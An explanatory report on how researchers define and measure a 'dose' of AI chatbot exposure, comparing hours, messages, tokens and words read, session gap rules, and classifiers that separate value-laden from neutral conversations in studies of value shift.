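# Defining and measuring the dose of AI exposure

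## What a dose of AI exposure means

A dose of AI exposure is a number that summarises how much contact a person has had with the output of AI systems. Researchers need this number when they ask whether people who use AI more also change more, for instance in their values. The word "dose" comes from medicine and toxicology, where the amount of a drug or pollutant has an obvious unit. Contact with a chatbot has several possible units, such as hours, messages and words, and a person can score high on one and low on another.

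The simplest study would compare people who have been exposed to AI with people who have not, without measuring a dose. But people with no exposure are now hard to find. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that 49% use chatbots. It also found that 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, while 30% do not and 10% are unsure. So at most 40% of US adults do neither, and some of them presumably read emails or articles that a model wrote.

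Abstainers also differ from users in ways other than exposure. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 77% of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, against 34% of those under 30. Among non-users, 60% give lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worry about their personal information and 45% distrust the answers. Gottfried and colleagues put chatbot use at 66% among upper-income adults and 41% among lower-income ones. Comparing users with abstainers therefore largely means comparing younger, richer people with older, poorer and warier ones, and the two groups' values probably differed to begin with.

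Even the line between the two groups depends on the survey question. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026. Some of the gap between 72% and Pew's 49% may be real growth over five months, but the Rutgers survey also asked about a wider set of tools and used a non-random online sample.

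Researchers therefore tend to compare heavier users with lighter ones. This reduces the problem of unlike groups but doesn't remove it. It also helps account for changes that would have happened anyway. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person's goals can shift over months through ageing, events and changes of circumstance. The change among light users gives a rough idea of how much heavy users would have changed without heavy use.

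### The basic terms

Exposure here means any contact a person has with the output of AI systems, whether or not they sought it. A dose is a number that summarises that exposure so it can be compared with an outcome. A dose metric, such as "total hours since January" or "messages in the last month", is the rule for calculating a dose from a record of exposure. Two researchers who apply different metrics to the same record will calculate different doses for the same person.

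The outcome is a value shift, which is a measured change in what a person considers important or right. One example is the difference between two scores on the same values questionnaire, taken 24 weeks apart. A researcher has to decide beforehand whether the direction of the shift matters. If half the heavy users move five points towards tradition and the other half move five points away from it, their average signed shift is zero even though all of them changed.

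Labour economists use "AI exposure" differently, to describe jobs rather than a person's contact with AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) rates 18,796 occupation-task pairs on whether a current AI system could at least halve the time the task takes at equal quality. The paper explicitly separates this rating from adoption. A paralegal can therefore have a highly exposed job without ever having used a chatbot, and a pensioner who talks to one every night has no occupational exposure. Some occupational scores are built from platform logs of real use, and *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows that these also reflect who happens to use the platform.

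Chatbot researchers also haven't settled on how to use the terms "dose" and "exposure". In a four-week trial of models tuned to seek a relationship with the user, Kirk and colleagues call the strength of the tuning "dose" and repeated use of the models "exposure".

### Four invented users

The four people below are invented test cases for each dose metric, and their records cover 24 weeks. A message is one turn that a user sends to an AI system. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. Value-laden messages belong to exchanges about what is good, right, important or worth doing. A request to fix a bug in code, for example, is neutral.

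| Invented user | Hours a week | Messages a week | Generated tokens a week | Value-laden share of messages | Weeks of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10 | 40 | 500,000 | 1% | 1–24 |
| Advice-seeker | 2 | 60 | 30,000 | 50% | 1–24 |
| Lapsed user | 8 | 50 | 40,000 | 10% | 1–12 |
| Search reader | no account | no account | not known | not known | 1–24 |

The search reader sends no messages to chatbots and would truthfully say in a survey that they never use one. But they read AI summaries in search results, so their exposure is above zero, even though their dose would be zero by most metrics.

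### What can vary in a dose

Amount, frequency and duration are the parts that most definitions share. The review *Psychosocial interventions to support parenting among parents with cancer* applies them to counselling: amount is the number of sessions, frequency is how often they come, and duration is the span of the whole programme. Rowbotham, Conte and Hawe (2019), in *Variation in the operationalisation of dose in implementation of health promotion interventions*, reviewed 130 articles on school lessons, leaflets, phone counselling and the like. They cite a formula from research on early childhood education that combines the parts:

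cumulative dosage = session length × frequency × length of programme

This formula doesn't account for how often someone uses AI. A person who talks to a chatbot for two hours every Sunday and a person who talks to one for 24 minutes every weekday both reach 48 hours after 24 weeks.

Timing can matter even when total exposure is the same. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions signs of depression ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in a single conversation, but may point to a worsening condition if the mentions are spread over ten weekly sessions, although the volume of text is about the same. Among the invented users, timing matters most for the lapsed one, who would answer a questionnaire in week 24 after twelve weeks without AI.

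Potency is how much a unit of exposure changes the outcome, given what the model says and how it says it. An hour with a model that argues for a moral position may change a person's values more than an hour with one that formats spreadsheets. Researchers could include potency in the dose, and Rowbotham and colleagues found health researchers doing similar things, counting quality of delivery and even participants' satisfaction as part of a single "dose". But any weight for potency has to be based on something other than the outcome under study. If a researcher gives a conversation extra weight because the person changed after it, dose and change will rise together even if the conversation had no effect.

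We should also distinguish between what a system produced, what the person read, and what the person took in. Toxicologists have terms for similar distinctions. *Exposure Calculations*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines exposure as contact with a pollutant at the outer boundary of the body, and dose as the amount that gets inside in a usable form. It then divides dose into the potential dose, which a person breathes in or swallows, the absorbed dose, which passes through the lung or gut lining, and the biologically effective dose, which reaches the organ where the harm occurs.

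The parallel with text is loose but useful. The programmer's assistant generates 500,000 tokens in ten hours, or about 830 a minute, which is faster than most people read. Much of that could be code that goes straight into a file. The programmer will remember some of the text they do read, but only a little of what they remember may bear on anything they value. A platform's log holds the text the system produced, but a researcher usually has to infer the later stages.

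In health programmes, measures of dose that come closer to what participants mentally take in do not always predict outcomes better. Rowbotham and colleagues describe a programme in which the amount staff delivered had a greater effect on health outcomes than the amount participants took up. They also caution that counting the activities pupils remember at the end would be a doubtful measure on its own, since conscious recall may not capture everything a programme does. What people recall of a chatbot conversation could likewise miss some of its effects.

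### Which changes count

Researchers attribute many long-run effects to chatbots, including value shift. Mitchell and colleagues define longitudinal effects as those that appear or grow only with longer periods of interaction, and sort them into four groups.

- **Socio-affective:** attachment to the AI as if to a person, and emotional dependence that crowds out human company.
- **Cognitive:** loss of skills that people hand over to the AI, and misplaced trust in its answers.
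- **Epistemic:** reinforcement of delusions, gradual convergence of political and moral views, persuasion spread thinly over many sessions, and "value & goal drift".
- **Clinical:** new or worsening mental-health problems, and compulsive use.

Value and goal drift is a shift in a person's higher-level goals, preferences and values under prolonged exposure. It is the closest match to value shift, but it also includes the moral part of convergence, because a person whose views on punishment or charity move towards everyone else's has changed their view of what is right. Mitchell and colleagues expect this drift to show only over developmental time, the scale on which people grow and change. If they are right, a study of a few weeks could miss it however well it measured the dose.

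### Standard deviation, correlation and slope

Three statistics recur in comparisons of dose with change. To illustrate them, suppose five more invented people use AI for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours a week, and their scores on a values questionnaire change by 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4 points, respectively.

The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. The average here is 6 hours, and the five people's hours differ from it by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4. The squares of those differences are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which average 8. The standard deviation is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 hours. The same steps give about 1.4 points for the value shifts.

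The correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 all the points lie on a rising straight line, at −1 they all lie on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. For these five people it is 0.8.

The regression slope describes how steep the relation is. It belongs to the straight line that makes the squared vertical gaps between line and points as small as possible in total, and it equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations:

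slope = correlation × (standard deviation of value shift ÷ standard deviation of dose)

Here the dose-response slope is 0.8 × 1.41 ÷ 2.83, or 0.4 points of value shift for each extra weekly hour. The slope depends on the unit of exposure, so in minutes it would be about 0.007 points, while the correlation would stay at 0.8.

Fitting a single slope also assumes that each extra hour has the same effect. Rowbotham and colleagues warn that talking about dose tends to encourage this assumption, and that real programmes may have thresholds. If AI use had no effect below five hours a week and a large effect above that, the fitted line would overstate the effect of an extra hour for light users and could understate it near the threshold.

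### From a slope to a cause

Suppose a study finds a clear positive slope. The tempting conclusion is that heavier users changed more, so AI use changed them. That inference rests on four premises:

1. The measured dose is close to the true dose.
2. The dose metric counts the thing that does the changing.
3. The use came before the change.
4. Nothing else drives both the use and the change.

When the AI use did not come first, there may be reverse causation, where the change in a person leads to the use. For example, a person who is losing their faith may start asking a chatbot about ethics because their values are already changing. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes this point about loneliness. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to the assistant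 because of the isolation, or both.

Confounding occurs when a third factor drives both AI use and the outcome. A student who moves to a new city for university may use AI more for coursework and also change their values because of new friends. Li and colleagues cite a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned types of conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so the trial cannot show whether the extra use caused the harm.

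Better measurement of the dose will not remove confounding, and it addresses reverse causation only to the extent that dated records show whether the exposure or the outcome came first. The first two premises, however, are questions of measurement, and they are the subject here.

Researchers often assume, without examining it, that the measured dose is close to the true one. Wu, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, counted about 2,000 papers from two years that analysed the risks of environmental exposures. Only 39 mentioned measurement error or uncertainty in the exposure, and 15 assessed its effect on their results. Such errors can bias the estimated slope of the dose-response relation, make a real relation harder to detect, and hide its shape.

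A measure of dose can be accurate and still count the wrong thing. The 2026 Finnish guideline *Defining the Level of Need and Total Intervention Time* describes a course of children's speech therapy with one 45-minute session a week for ten weeks. That is 7.5 hours of therapy, or 900 teaching episodes at 90 a session. A therapist who worked at half the pace would deliver the same hours but only 450 episodes. If the episodes are what help the child, an accurate record of hours would miss the difference. Rowbotham and colleagues describe a school tobacco programme in India where the share of teachers who had received training predicted the results better than the time spent on the lessons did.

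Both measurement premises matter just as much when a study finds no slope. If heavier users did not change more than lighter ones, AI use may have had no effect on their values. Or the study may have put the programmer at the top of the scale and the advice-seeker near the bottom, even though the advice-seeker had nearly all the conversations that could change anyone's values.

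## Counting use in hours, messages and tokens

The choice of measure determines whether the programmer or the advice-seeker counts as the heavier user. Many studies measure volume, meaning how often people use AI, how long they spend on it, or how much text they exchange with it, whatever the topic. The data usually come from a log that lists each message with its sender, time and sometimes text.

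### Six measures of volume

Six volume metrics matter here:

- Active days are the calendar days on which a person used the system at least once.
- Sessions are unbroken stretches of use. A session ends when the person has been idle for longer than some chosen gap.
- Hours are the summed lengths of the sessions, or an estimate built up message by message.
- Messages are the turns that the user sends.
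- Generated tokens measure the text that the system writes, including text that nobody opens.
- Words read are the words of that output that the person actually read.

A platform's log is enough to compute all of these except words read, which researchers have to estimate.

Even a simple count, such as the number of active days, needs a precise rule. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, defines an active day as one on which the user started a session. A chat that runs from 23:50 to 00:10 therefore adds one active day, but it would add two if the researchers had counted every day with a message.

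### How a log becomes hours

Hours are harder to compute, because a text log usually records when someone sent a message but not when they stopped paying attention. Researchers usually estimate hours with a gap rule. If more than, say, 30 minutes pass between two messages, the second message starts a new session, and each session lasts from its first message to its last.

Suppose the advice-seeker sends six messages in a day, at 9:00, 9:04, 9:10, 9:50, 9:55 and 13:00. If a 30-minute gap ends a session, the log splits after 9:10 and 9:55 into three sessions of 10, 5 and 0 minutes, or 15 minutes in all. The message at 13:00 adds nothing to the total, although the person must have spent some time typing it and reading the answer.

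In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) estimated time spent without grouping messages into sessions. They counted the time between one message and the next if the next came within a minute, and 15 seconds otherwise. The table applies both kinds of rule to the advice-seeker's six messages.

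| Rule | Sessions | Minutes of use |
|---|---|---|
| New session after more than 5 idle minutes | 4 | 9 |
| New session after more than 30 idle minutes | 3 | 15 |
| New session after more than 60 idle minutes | 2 | 55 |
| Phang and colleagues' rule | none | 1.5 |

The same morning can be counted as 1.5 minutes of use or 55, while the number of messages stays at six. We can't tell from the log which figure is closest, because it doesn't show what the advice-seeker did in the 40 minutes after 9:10. If they were reading the answer and thinking about it, 55 minutes is about right, but if they were in a meeting, 15 minutes is better.

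A longer gap can only add time, so totals from studies with different gaps are not comparable. The choice of gap can also change how people rank within a study. It may add or remove most of the total for someone who thinks for half an hour between messages, but it hardly affects the total for someone who sends a message every few seconds.

Under Phang and colleagues' rule, the time counted drops sharply once a person takes more than a minute to reply. A reply after 59 seconds counts as 59 seconds, but a reply after 61 seconds of reading counts as 15. The researchers tested the rule on voice conversations, whose real length they could compute from the audio clips, and found that it broadly tracked the length but tended to underestimate it. They also warn that it may undercount text use especially, because people who type often put a long question into one message, and the rule largely misses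 the time they spend writing it.

### Hard cases

Some ordinary ways of using AI produce very different doses under different metrics. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Time from start to finish | Messages | Words generated | Words probably read or heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute chat, then the tab stays open for five hours | 5 h 10 min | 6 | 900 | 900 |
| Ten-minute voice conversation | 10 min | 40 | 700 | 700 |
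| Agent works for three hours and returns one paragraph | 3 h | 1 | 150,000 | 100 |
| User pastes in a 5,000-word report and asks for a summary | 3 min | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| One long answer | 5 min | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Twenty short answers | 15 min | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The open tab is mainly a problem for counting hours. The researchers in the Ash study capped each session at 120 minutes for this reason. The cap would cut the first case from over five hours to two, which is still twelve times the real use. It would also cut a real three-hour conversation to two hours. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, recorded the time from page load to the end of the task and, separately, the time the page spent out of view. Subtracting the second from the first removes much of the idle time, though a page can stay in view on a screen that nobody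 is watching.

Voice distorts message counts. Phang and colleagues point out that someone typing may ask many questions in one message and get one response, while someone speaking may ask them one at a time. The same conversation could therefore take several times as many messages by voice as by text. Minutes are easier to measure for voice, since researchers can add up the lengths of the audio clips, but counting words requires a transcript.

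An agent, a system that carries out a long task with little supervision, can generate a large dose of tokens while having almost no contact with the person. If it works alone for three hours, a researcher could record three hours of use by counting its working time, or close to zero by treating the long gap between messages as a break between sessions.

Pasted documents inflate a token count that includes the user's side. The report in the table, for example, adds 5,000 words that the AI system didn't write. A count of all the tokens a model processes may even include the report again with every follow-up question, because the model processes the earlier conversation each time. Counting only the tokens the model generates avoids this. Researchers who want to know how much the user wrote can check keystroke counts, as in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, since a long message with few keystrokes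 was probably pasted.

### The four users after 24 weeks

Multiplying the weekly figures by the weeks of use (twelve for the lapsed user, 24 for the others) gives each invented user a total.

| Invented user | Hours | Messages | Generated tokens | Most words they could have read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 240 | 960 | 12,000,000 | 3,456,000 |
| Advice-seeker | 48 | 1,440 | 720,000 | 540,000 |
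| Lapsed user | 96 | 600 | 480,000 | 360,000 |
| Search reader | 0 | 0 | 0 | not known |

The three chatbot users rank in a different order by hours, by messages and by tokens. From most to least, the order is programmer, lapsed user, advice-seeker by hours; advice-seeker, programmer, lapsed user by messages; and programmer, advice-seeker, lapsed user by tokens. The programmer has five times the advice-seeker's hours and nearly seventeen times the tokens, but only two thirds of the messages.

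The last column is an upper limit. Nobody can read more words than the system wrote, or more than their reading speed allows in the time they spent:

words read ≤ the smaller of (0.75 × generated tokens) and (reading speed × time)

The rough estimate of 0.75 English words per token comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), and may be inaccurate for computer code. At an assumed 240 words a minute, the programmer could have read at most 38% of what the assistant wrote, and probably read far less, because they also spent time typing, testing and waiting. The advice-seeker and the lapsed user had time to read everything.

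Ranking users by a different unit can change the result of a study. Suppose the values of the programmer, the advice-seeker and the lapsed user shift by 1, 5 and 2 points. The correlation between dose and value shift is then −0.85 if dose is measured in hours, −0.68 in tokens and 0.78 in messages. From the same accurate log, a researcher who counted hours or tokens would report that heavier users changed less, while one who counted messages would report that they changed more. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, but a large sample of similar people would show the same reversal.

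### What OpenAI's usage study counts

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, measured use in messages. They report that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Messages suited their aim of finding out what people use the chatbot for, because an automatic classifier can label each one as work or leisure, or as programming or cooking, without anyone at the company reading it. An hour can't be labeled this way because it can include both work and leisure. The classifiers also used some of the preceding messages, since a message such as "make it shorter" is hard to classify alone.

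For their main sample, the researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. This works for estimating what people ask about, but not for measuring a person's dose, which requires all of their messages. Their growth data are better suited to measuring dose because they record how many messages each user sent each day, from which a researcher could compute both total messages and active days.

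The authors also drew two samples from a group of about 130,000 users. In one, people appear in proportion to how many messages they send. The other takes at most six messages from each person, so the heaviest users can't dominate it. Averaging over messages describes typical use, but studies of value shift need to describe a typical user, which requires averaging over people.

A task's share of use also depends on the unit. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Its share of generated tokens is probably larger, since a short request can produce pages of code.

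### A trial that measured time

The trial mentioned earlier as the companion to Phang and colleagues' study makes the most detailed use of time as a dose. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not values.

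The researchers estimated daily minutes with the one-minute rule described above. They preferred minutes to messages because the trial mixed voice with text. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, so most did little more than the minimum. The lightest user averaged 1.01 minutes a day and the heaviest 27.65.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, more daily time went with worse results on all four outcomes. The regression coefficients, which are slopes with other factors held constant, were:

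| Outcome | Coefficient of daily time |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.03 |
| Socialising with people | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | 0.04 |

The analysis held constant people's initial scores, age and gender, and the mode and kind of conversation they were assigned. Each coefficient had a p-value below 0.0001, meaning there would be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a relation at least this strong if there were really none. If the unit is one minute a day, as on the paper's graphs, ten extra minutes a day went with one extra point of emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5.

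The March version also reported that, with daily time held constant, people in both voice groups ended the study less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions but still links voluntary use to worse outcomes.

There was also reason to doubt the benefits of voice because the assigned mode seems to have affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16, although the timing rule may exaggerate the gap. A text user who averages five minutes is keener than most in their group, while an engaging-voice user with the same average is less keen than most in theirs. Holding time constant therefore compares different sorts of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent.

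### Why the link with time is not causal

Because people chose their own minutes above the five-minute minimum, confounding or reverse causation could explain the link. In the same data, Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot longer, though the correlation was only −0.09. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was stronger, at −0.217. Starting differences in socialising are therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, and Fang and colleagues adjusted for them. But adjusting for a score from day one can't account for later events. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and use the chatbot more, without the chatbot contributing to their loneliness.

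The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after people had been using the chatbot for a week. The baseline scores for these two outcomes would therefore include part of any early effect of heavy use.

Longer studies show that how people feel can also predict how much they use chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and the direction it found depended partly on how the researchers measured the outcome. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use the chatbots more. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*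 reports that Fang and the other researchers were wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful.

### Two metrics on the same people

Few studies report how two volume metrics relate to outcomes in the same people, and those that do are small or exploratory. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), 107 people discussed their goals with a chatbot for about 22 minutes on average. Those who talked for longer felt more accountable for their goals (a correlation of 0.22), but the number of messages they sent had almost no relation to accountability (0.02). People who sent more messages did set more specific goals (0.24). Neither metric predicted goal progress, the main outcome.

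A sample of 107 is too small to pin down correlations of this size, so these results don't establish that time builds a sense of obligation or that messages sharpen plans. The true value behind the 0.22 could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 0.39. The researchers also tested six correlations, which makes it more likely that at least one would look notable by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.008. The two notable results had p-values of 0.023 and 0.014, so neither passes.

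*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who sent more messages to a companion chatbot had a larger drop in loneliness, while those who wrote more words per message did not. This fits the idea that the back-and-forth matters more than the amount a person writes. The evidence is weak, though, since the p-value for messages was 0.046, and people may have sent more messages because they were enjoying the conversation.

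Some measures of use vary little between people in the same study. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), which tested chatbots modelled on their own users, people sent an average of 13.1 messages (standard deviation 2.0) and spent an average of 539 seconds (standard deviation 292). Two people one standard deviation below and above the average would differ by only four messages, but by almost ten minutes. A researcher who used messages as the dose would have had little variation between people to analyse.

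A few very heavy users can create the opposite problem by dominating the fitted line. In the Ash study, researchers replaced each count of sessions, messages and minutes, *x*, with log(*x* + 1) before relating it to outcomes. This shrinks the differences among heavy users. The gap between the programmer's 960 messages and the advice-seeker's 1,440 becomes 0.4, while the gap between 0 and 10 messages becomes 2.4. The ranking stays the same, but the slope now describes the effect of multiplying use rather than adding to it.

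The definition of a "heavy user" also affects who gets counted as one. Phang and colleagues ranked people in the trial by total minutes, but in their study of ordinary ChatGPT users they selected "power users" by messages. Anyone among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a single day entered the group and stayed in it. A person could therefore qualify with one day of very heavy use, while someone with steady, moderate use and a larger total might never qualify.

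### Matching the metric to the mechanism

The best metric depends on how AI use might change people. If the worry is that it takes up time they would have spent with friends, hours are the natural choice because they measure time unavailable for other activities. Fang and colleagues' finding on socialising is at least consistent with that worry. The hours should exclude idle tabs and unattended agents, which take up none of the person's time.

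Counting active days is more useful than counting hours if the suspected mechanism is habit. Someone who asks a chatbot for a minute's advice before every decision may depend on it more than someone who uses it for one long evening a week. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults how long ago they first used a chatbot, how often they used it, how long their sessions lasted and how much their use had changed. Frequency separated people who considered themselves dependent from the rest more clearly than change in use did. But these are self-reports, and people may call themselves dependent partly because they notice how often they use the chatbot.

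Counting messages makes sense if the effect depends on an exchange, as when a person defends a view, reads a reply to their exact objection and then revises the view. Each turn is another chance for that to happen. Counting words read is better if people simply absorb claims and ways of framing an issue, as they might from a newspaper. Generated tokens have no obvious psychological meaning and are useful here mainly as an upper limit on words read.

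For value shift, messages and words read are therefore the most plausible of the six metrics, and hours are a rough stand-in. Words read can also give the search reader a dose above zero, provided a browser record shows which AI summaries appeared on the screen. None of the six captures order, although Li and colleagues argue that the same actions can have different consequences in a different order, and that a later response can correct an earlier mistake. A researcher needs to choose the main metric before seeing the outcomes, since trying all six and reporting the strongest slope would make a chance finding more likely.

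## Separating value-laden from neutral content

Counts of messages or words give a question about a syntax error the same weight as a question about leaving a marriage. A researcher who expects only the second to affect someone's values has to separate the two kinds of content and decide how much each should count.

Value-laden content consists of exchanges about what is good, right, important or worth doing. A rough test is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still want different answers because they care about different things. For example, they could want different answers about whether to lie to protect a friend, but not about the boiling point of water.

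Many ordinary requests fall between these extremes. A request for a plan to run ten kilometres by June already includes a goal, but if someone asks what their fitness goals should be, the model has to decide whether health, strength or looks matter most. Asking for the date of a treaty is neutral and asking whether it was fair is value-laden. Asking what caused a war falls in between, because an account of causes often assigns blame. Writing a shop's apology for a late parcel is routine, but writing someone's apology to their sister requires judging what they did wrong and what they owe her.

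Code can raise the same problem. A line of code that stops benefit payments after one missed appointment applies a view of what claimants deserve, even though the request to fix the benefits system may look purely technical. The programmer may be copying the rule from the law without thinking about whether it is fair.

### Topic, request and reply

Values can enter an exchange through its topic, the user's request or the model's reply, and a classifier that checks only one of these can miss values that enter through the others.

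*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to label user messages from 4.30 million public chatbot conversations, with separate labels for the topic, the user's purpose and any political position the user expressed. A request to summarise an immigration form and an attack on immigration policy share a topic, but only the attack expresses a position. Most of the political conversations were practical, with users asking for information, drafts or help with documents.

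Around the 2024 US presidential election, the separate labels revealed a change that a count of political topics would mostly have missed. After the Associated Press called the result, Americans' political conversations contained more opinions, stronger emotion and more extreme positions, although Americans did not raise politics much more often.

Topic is also a poor guide to whether requests outside politics are value-laden. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 people ran their ChatGPT or Claude chat histories through a classifier that detects subjective personal questions. Such questions made up 29% of messages about work and learning and 25% of messages about relationships. Treating all work messages as neutral would have excluded a large part of these people's value-laden use.

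A reply may depend on values even when the user mentions none. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) give the example of a student who asks for career advice. Any recommendation has to balance income, fulfilment and family expectations. The researchers define an AI value as a normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. Their classifier found no AI value in 1.4% of 308,210 subjective conversations with Claude, and no user value in 54.9%.

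Part of that gap comes from the method. The researchers counted the AI's values even when a reply only implied them, but counted users' values only when users stated them, to protect privacy. In addition, the most common AI values were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, which seem unlikely to change many people's views of right and wrong. Treating a reply as value-laden whenever it contains a value is therefore a very loose criterion.

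### How a classifier labels messages

Researchers use a language model to classify messages because there are millions of them, too many to read by hand, and because the people in Cheng and colleagues' study often misjudged their own habits. Cheng and colleagues describe the steps for WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share.

A model, told to use a low threshold, first checked the English conversations for messages containing anything personal or subjective. This left 60,376 prompts. The researchers then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro definitions and examples of eight roles a user might want an AI to play, and it labeled each prompt with the dominant role or "not applicable". The roles differ in whether the request concerns beliefs or actions, and in whether the user wants a verdict or help thinking. The researchers call requests for a verdict "oracle"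 use.

| Concerns | Task | Asks for a verdict | Asks for help in thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: say why I procrastinate | Contextualizer: list common reasons people procrastinate |
| Beliefs | Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: say whether my manager was unfair | Deliberator: explain what might make the criticism fair |
| Actions | Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: set my fitness goals | Strategist: suggest ways to choose fitness goals |
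| Actions | Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: write a message cancelling dinner | Editor: make my own draft warmer |

Borderline cases needed extra rules. A person who asks for "a good place to start" wants a Strategist, because they are not looking for a single definitive answer. A message that only expresses a feeling, such as sadness, counts as not applicable, even though the user may want advice.

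The classifier assigned one of the eight roles to 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the prompts in ThoughtTrace, a newer collection of 8,526 prompts from 1,058 people. The WildChat prompts had already passed the loose filter, so the share of all WildChat messages must be much lower than 18%.

These roles only partly match the definition of value-laden content. A user who asks whether a text message means a friend is upset makes the AI an Interpreter, but the question is mostly about the friend's mood. The typology also leaves out fiction, although a story about revenge may deal with right and wrong more directly than a request for weekend plans. A study of value shift could use the same method but would need its own definitions.

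### How well the labels agree

To validate the classifier, two expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages, with up to 30 from each of the classifier's categories. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The classifier and the first annotator chose the same label for 157 messages, or 72%. Given how often each used each label, they would have matched on about 14% by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.72 − 0.14) ÷ (1 − 0.14), or about 0.67. It was 0.71 between the classifier and the second annotator, and 0.67 between the two annotators.

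The classifier agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. A better model might not raise agreement much, because some of the disagreement comes from the categories.

Broad categories are less affected by this than narrow ones. The two annotators found similar numbers of requests for a verdict (108 and 106), but their counts of requests for a Strategist differed more (45 and 30). The classifier found 120 requests for a verdict, and each annotator agreed with it on 94 of them. It did worst on the Interpreter role, where one annotator accepted only 9 of its 30 labels and the other only 14. The researchers suspect that it often mislabelled requests because of their topic. For example, it applied the Interpreter label to a question about whether a relationship would improve, but both annotators labelled the question Evaluator because they read it as a request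 for a prediction.

Results also depend on how researchers word the instructions. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers studied Claude conversations through an automated tool, and warns that a poorly phrased question can produce misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch because, for privacy reasons, nobody reads the conversations. Some questions that had worked on WildChat failed on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. A kappa measured on one platform may therefore not hold on another.

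### How common value-laden content is

Several other studies indicate roughly how much AI use is value-laden. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs that users were handing over their judgment to Claude.

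Sharma and colleagues rated the delegation of value judgments on a scale from none to severe. At the mild level, a user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values. At the moderate level, they regularly ask it to decide what is right or wrong, and at the severe level they systematically hand over moral judgment. The "none" rating includes conversations in which the AI helps users clarify their own values, so a conversation with that rating isn't necessarily neutral.

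| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Claude conversations with subjective replies | 44% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Donated messages with a subjective personal question | 22% |
| Anthropic | US Claude conversations touching politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Zu | Public conversations with political content | 3.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe delegation of value judgments | 0.01–0.1% |
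| Anthropic | US Claude conversations asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |

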